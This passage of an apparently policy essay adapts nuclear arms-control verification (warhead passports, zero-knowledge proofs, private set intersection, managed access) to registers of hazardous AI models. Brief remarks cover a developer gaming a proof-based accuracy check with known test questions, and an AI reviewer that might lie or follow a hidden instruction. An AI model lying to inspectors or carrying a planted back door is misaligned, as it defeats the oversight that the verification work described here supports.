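*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) extends the idea from a list of sites to the history of each warhead. Past treaties between the United States and Russia counted missiles and bombers, and neither side wanted to show the other where its warheads currently were. Under the proposal, each warhead has a secret "passport". Whenever someone moves, repairs or dismantles the warhead, its owner adds a record of details such as the time, location, operation and staff.

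The owner salts and hashes each field separately, joins the results in a small Merkle tree, and sends only the root to the other country. It derives all the salts from a secret key, so it doesn't have to store millions of them. Each record also contains the root of the warhead's previous record, which links the warhead's history. The other country can't see these links or tell how many warheads the records describe.

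Each record comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the change followed the treaty's rules. For example, the proof can show that a journey took a permitted time and ended at a permitted site, without identifying the site. If a blizzard delays a train beyond the limit, the owner can't produce the normal proof, so it has to flag the record as an exception and explain the delay.

At agreed intervals, each country can challenge the other to open chosen fields of chosen records. Opened fields can reveal the contents of unopened ones. In one example, the United States opens a record's location and operation fields and its link to the previous record. Russia learns that the warhead was undergoing maintenance in Texas. Russia can also work out from the rules that the previous record had the same location and listed the warhead as inactive, although the United States didn't open those fields.

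Preparing and generating a proof took about 37 minutes on a rented server, and checking it took about 23 milliseconds. At 10,000 records a day, 30 years of commitments and challenge responses would need only 22.3 gigabytes. Proofs are slow to generate mainly because the system uses both an American and a Russian hash function. Perry and Zhukov say a function designed for such proofs would be far faster. The project team demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

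A model's passport could record its training, each transfer to a new holder and its deletion. The proofs could show that nobody moved it to an undeclared site or extended its retention date without approval. If each of the hypothetical laboratory's 400 models had ten events, the proofs would take one server about 103 days. Sixteen servers could finish in a week, though the work would be spread over several years.

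The serious difficulty is that a laboratory has much less reason to keep perfect records of its checkpoints than a country has to keep track of its warheads. Perry and Zhukov rely on the two countries' existing warhead databases, which they expect to be accurate because losing track of a nuclear weapon is dangerous for its owner. And if someone secretly copied a model, the original's passport would not show it.

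### Proofs about sealed entries

Laboratories could use zero-knowledge proofs without full passports. A laboratory might prove that all its sealed entries have retention dates before 2029, that every holder is on an approved list, or that no base model exceeds a certain size. Inspectors would learn only that the statement is true of the entries.

Inspectors could work out the value in a sealed field from yes-or-no answers alone, by asking whether it falls in one range after another. Twenty well-chosen questions can distinguish among about a million possibilities, so the treaty should fix the list of questions in advance. Daley recommends testing how much information a system leaks when someone queries it repeatedly and combines the answers with other data.

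Luck and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer who knew the test questions could use a valid proof to certify a model as over 99% accurate, even though it scored below 30% on new questions of the same kind. Inspectors therefore need to keep test questions as secret for sealed models as for models they can run.

### Comparing two registers

Two governments might want to check whether the same model appears in both their registers, which could indicate a theft or an unreported transfer, without revealing their other entries. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection allows this. In one common method, each side scrambles both sets of hashes with its own secret number. The order of scrambling doesn't affect the result, so a model in both registers produces matching values.

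In a version with small numbers, both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Each has a model whose hash converts to the number 2. Washington's secret number is 3, so it sends 2<sup>3</sup> = 8. Beijing's is 5, so it raises the 8 to the fifth power and gets a remainder of 16. Beijing sends 2<sup>5</sup> = 32, which leaves 9, and Washington cubes the 9 and also gets 16. The match shows that they have a model in common, because different models would have given different final numbers. Real systems use numbers so large that neither side can work out the other's secret or test guesses about its entries.

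Comparing two registers of 400 models would take an ordinary computer a few seconds at most. Perry and Zhukov mention related proposals for screening synthetic DNA orders and checking chemical trade records, where the parties also want to find problems without disclosing their records.

The method assumes that both sides enter their true registers. A government could add the hashes of stolen files to find out whether they were genuine, so each side should first prove that its inputs match the commitments it has filed. A government that had stolen a model could also leave it out of its register. The method also relies on older mathematics that a quantum computer could break, so a rival might store the messages now and decode them later. Newer methods avoid this weakness but usually need more computing.

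### Managed access

Inspectors eventually have to enter the laboratory, and managed access limits what they can see there. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit entry to a random share of rooms chosen by the inspectors. A host that uses these rights must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance in another way.

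The 1987 missile treaty depended on a similar compromise. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. According to Coe and Vaynman, the negotiators settled on limited visits and a sensor at a missile factory's exit, which showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

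The equivalent for a register would be the jointly trusted hashing machine. Behaviour tests could be coarse too. The Open Skies Treaty let countries photograph one another from the air, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution, and the host could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. Inspectors of HRM-0164 might receive its rate of harmful answers only to the nearest ten percentage points, which would be enough to support or contradict the entry but would reveal less about how well the laboratory's methods work.

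Keeping hazardous models away from everything else is probably the cheapest protection. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres apart from military sites, so that inspectors of one don't see the other. The invented laboratory could similarly move its 400 models to a separate storage system with its own staff accounts. Inspectors would then have no reason to open the disks that hold its products. They would still need to see the base model, which may be the laboratory's most valuable secret, to check its hash and replay the training.

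Scher and Thiergart also suggest that an AI system could review sensitive records and report only its conclusion. In principle, it could read every training log and e-mail, report whether the stated purpose was true, and then be erased. Both governments would have to trust the system not to miss evidence, lie or carry out a hidden instruction. Scher and Thiergart consider the idea underexplored and say it depends on favourable developments in AI safety.

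Each side has to be able to tolerate any such rule it imposes on the other. In her foreword to Pomper, Moon and colleagues (2024), *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail*, the former American negotiator Rose Gottemoeller notes that the US air force and navy will have to endure whatever the United States imposes on Russian bases. Pomper and colleagues rank inspection methods by intrusiveness, based on who collects the data, where and how often. It is less intrusive for the host to collect data and send it as a hash than for inspectors to collect the same data openly. Laboratories and governments could use a similar ranking to decide which checks on models to try first.

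| Method | Cost for the invented laboratory | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Salted commitments | Less than a second and about 100 bytes per entry | Routine in other fields |
| Escrow with proofs of absence | Under a second to build; about eight kilobytes per proof | Published design for nuclear sites, not yet adapted to models |
| Passports | About 37 minutes of computing per event | Prototype with invented warhead records |
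| Private comparison | Seconds | Established cryptography, but new to arms control |
| Managed access | Separate storage and a good deal of staff time | Decades of use in other treaties |

None of these methods can show whether a declaration is true. If a laboratory commits to a lie about its training data, the commitment is still binding and every proof about it will check out. Inspectors can discover the lie only by comparing the opened entry with evidence from outside the register, which is difficult for some fields. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) concludes that technical bottlenecks still prevent efficient checks on whether developers describe their training data truthfully.

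### Whether the leakage rules out agreement

One view is that governments can tolerate the leakage because rivals already know so much. For example, a foreign government learns little from a declaration that a university is studying the published emergent-misalignment models. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to do less harm in countries with a free press and civilian-owned sites, where there are fewer secrets to expose. Fears of exposure can also be exaggerated. In the mid-1980s, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that letting inspectors in would hardly change the balance of power.

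Bucknall and colleagues think verification research is one of the safer subjects for rivals to work on together, because it mostly confirms claims the parties have already made. They warn that inspectors in a data centre could still learn about its hardware and security. They also warn that a rival might plant a back door in a jointly built system, but think open development, with rewards for finding flaws, would reduce that risk.

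The opposite view is that no amount of cryptography will make access acceptable. Daley accepts that a state which expects a lasting lead in AI has little reason to warn its rivals about what it is doing. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, goes further, arguing that Washington and Beijing both make a category error when they treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. It sees AI as a general-purpose technology and says the real competition is over chips, factories, talent and energy.

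That criticism is weaker against a register of research models, which would not cap anything and would cover only a small part of a country's AI industry. The concern about secrets is stronger, but it varies by laboratory. A university that builds its models from public base models has almost no secrets to lose. A leading company would reveal something about its unreleased models, though separate storage and sealed lineage fields could minimize this. For an intelligence agency's laboratory, the project's existence may be the secret, and even a list of commitments padded with dummy entries would reveal it if the list came from that address.

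Politics may also change what governments will accept. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. If so, it would be useful to have tested methods ready in advance.

When the test-ban negotiators could not agree on inspections in 1963, they banned the tests they could detect from outside. Hazardous research models leave too few outside signs for a similar compromise. Governments that refused inspections could still exchange sealed commitments and agree to open them only after a leak or an attack. This would provide little reassurance in the meantime. But if someone traced the model used in an attack to a laboratory, that laboratory's government would have to prove it had declared the model or admit it hadn't.
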